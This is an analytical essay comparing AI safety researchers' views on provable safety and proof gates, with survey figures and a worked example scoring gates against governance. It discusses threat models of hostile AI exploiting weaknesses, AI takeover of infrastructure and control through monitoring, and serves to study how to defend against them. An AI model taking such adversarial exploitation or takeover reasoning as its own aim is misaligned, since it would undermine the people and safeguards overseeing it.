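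These figures can't be used directly in the example. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it spans three of the five threat models. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the kind of control a plotter wants. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. Finally, five years is a short time to judge a gradual loss of influence.

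The experts judged how severe each risk would be if governments and companies made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce it. They did not rate individual remedies, and each expert may have imagined different efforts. Even with such efforts, they gave five risks a better than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, including power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, suggests that problems such as market concentration and the replacement of workers "may be difficult to address through guardrails on AI models alone". It recommends considering competition policy and labour protections alongside technical solutions. No other passage in the three surveys connects a threat so closely to a type of remedy. The passage would support B's reasoning, but a guardrail on a model is much broader than a proof gate,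 and the researchers don't rank either one.

### The reasons researchers give

Public statements reveal more about researchers' reasons than the surveys do. Most of the statements below date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the researchers may have changed their minds since.

| | View of provable safety | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Tegmark | Essential for controlling powerful AI | Both threat model and feasibility |
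| Ammann | Worth serious investment, alongside other methods | Both threat model and feasibility |
| Dougherty | One useful layer of protection among several | Both, with emphasis on which proofs are practical |
| Dickson | Unlikely to solve the main threats soon | Feasibility |
| Hatfield-Dodds | Useful, but oversold | Feasibility, including whether it can compete |
| Kulveit and co-authors, and others concerned with structural risk | No ranking given | Not applicable |

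Of these researchers, Omohundro ranks provable safety highest, partly because he expects the adversary to be a powerful AI that will probably find and exploit every weakness. An occasional bug might be tolerable if it could only be triggered by chance, but not if an adversary is searching for it. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he concludes that any approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods. He and Tegmark make much the same argument in their paper.

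He is also optimistic about feasibility, because he expects AI to make proofs routine, and he doubts the alternatives. In the comments on Dickson's essay, he called alignment research and simulated attacks valuable but said they do nothing about the hundreds of millions of open-source AIs that people could easily adapt for cyberattacks. This resembles the version of the example in which B switches to gates because governance works half as well, since a method can rank first when the alternatives are weak.

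Ammann makes the more modest claim that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment. She doesn't say it should come first, and she wants a portfolio of methods that provides as much protection as possible whenever powerful AI arrives. Part of her reason is the threat she considers, which is AI that is too capable for today's tests but can't yet discover new physics. As she understood it when she wrote, the leading companies had no concrete plans for such AI.

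Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write the necessary models. She adds that every way of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that in her approach they are at least written down where people can check them. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects proofs because models are imperfect, since tests rest on imperfect assumptions too. But it doesn't show that anyone can write a good enough model of, say, an economy.

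Dougherty supports work on secure software and on gates for AI-written code, partly because a hardened power grid would slow an AI takeover. Dougherty is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it gains world-ending abilities, but considers proofs about a trained neural network unworkable. In one attempt on tiny networks, the work needed for a proof rose almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide could need close to a million times the work.

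Dickson's objections are almost entirely about feasibility. One example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021 with partly verified software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk (r = 0.2 in the earlier formula). Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Even a valid proof would leave most of the danger, which comes from rockets, parachutes and weather.

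Like C, Dickson still thinks that guarantees about physical machines, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, would be very valuable if they were practical. Producing them would remove Dickson's main objection.

Hatfield-Dodds seems to be in a similar position, though he has more than one objection. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification, favours a portfolio of approaches, and maintains a software-testing library with about a million users. But he considers the networks too large to verify and the world too poorly understood. He says that requiring synthesisers to prove DNA safe for humans would demand something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather researchers asked directly what they were worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen.

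In the comments on Ammann's essay, he called her programme "vaporware" and said it was "risible" to claim that anyone could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He added that he would love to see a demonstration project "and perhaps lose my bet". A successful demonstration would answer this part of his criticism, but it might not answer his other worry, that companies would prefer less restricted AI to a system that only produces verified tools.

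It is harder to tell how researchers who focus on structural risk rank proof gates. Neither Kulveit and co-authors nor Google DeepMind has said that they rank gates low, though a reader could easily infer this from the former's argument or the latter's definition of structural risks. A researcher can worry about structural risk and still consider gates the best use of the next million pounds, perhaps because many other people already work on governance.

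### Do threat models explain the disagreement?

Threat models explain some of the disagreement about provable safety, but researchers worried about the same threat still disagree. Ammann and the control researchers both want to contain powerful AI that may be hostile, but she proposes formal models and proofs, while they rely more on monitoring. Omohundro and Dougherty both want to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, but according to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather try to close the world–specification gap than rely fully on several imperfect layers of defence.

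Even researchers who agree about both the threat and the difficulties of proofs can rank provable safety differently. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mostly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds's talk but worked on guaranteed safe AI anyway. The commenter expected the approach to benefit from better language models and thought its conceptual problems were easier than those of alignment or control.

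Researchers also disagree partly because "formal verification of AI" can mean two different things. Hatfield-Dodds says that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a large model. Dougherty agrees, Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro accepts that such proofs are unlikely to be practical for the networks behind today's AI. All three want to verify something else, mostly software and other outputs. Anyone who takes the term to mean verifying the weights will rank formal verification low for a reason that its main advocates accept.

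However, feasibility depends partly on the threat model, so a researcher who calls proofs feasible and one who calls them hopeless may be picturing different threats. Dickson's main examples are engineered viruses and misinformation, which do harm through human bodies and minds. Omohundro, replying to another reader of Dickson's essay, wrote that he was focused on "making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks". He has made much broader claims elsewhere, but on that narrower goal he and Dickson disagree less than they seem to. It is practical to prove things about a mail server, but not about what a false news story will do to its readers.

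Feasibility still seems to account for most of the open disagreement. Ammann described the critiques by Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive she knew of, and both mainly concern what proofs can achieve. But the published debate probably understates the role of threat models, because somebody like C, who cares about misalignment and doubts that gates would help, has a reason to write a critique, while somebody like B may work on elections, labour law or competition policy and never mention proof gates. Expected timelines, disciplinary background and funding style could also explain some of the differences. At the February 2026 summit, for example, people who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

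A better survey could separate these explanations by asking each researcher for the numbers in the worked example. Analysts could then give everyone the same estimate of what gates achieve and see whose ranking changed. A and B both thought gates would remove 30 per cent of misalignment risk, and C thought 5 per cent, so the average is about 22 per cent. With that figure, gates score 0.16 and governance 0.07 for both A and C, so C switches to gates. For B, gates score 0.07 and governance 0.10, so B still prefers governance. If most real critics switched as C does, researchers would learn more from a convincing demonstration of a gate than from further argument about which threat is worst.
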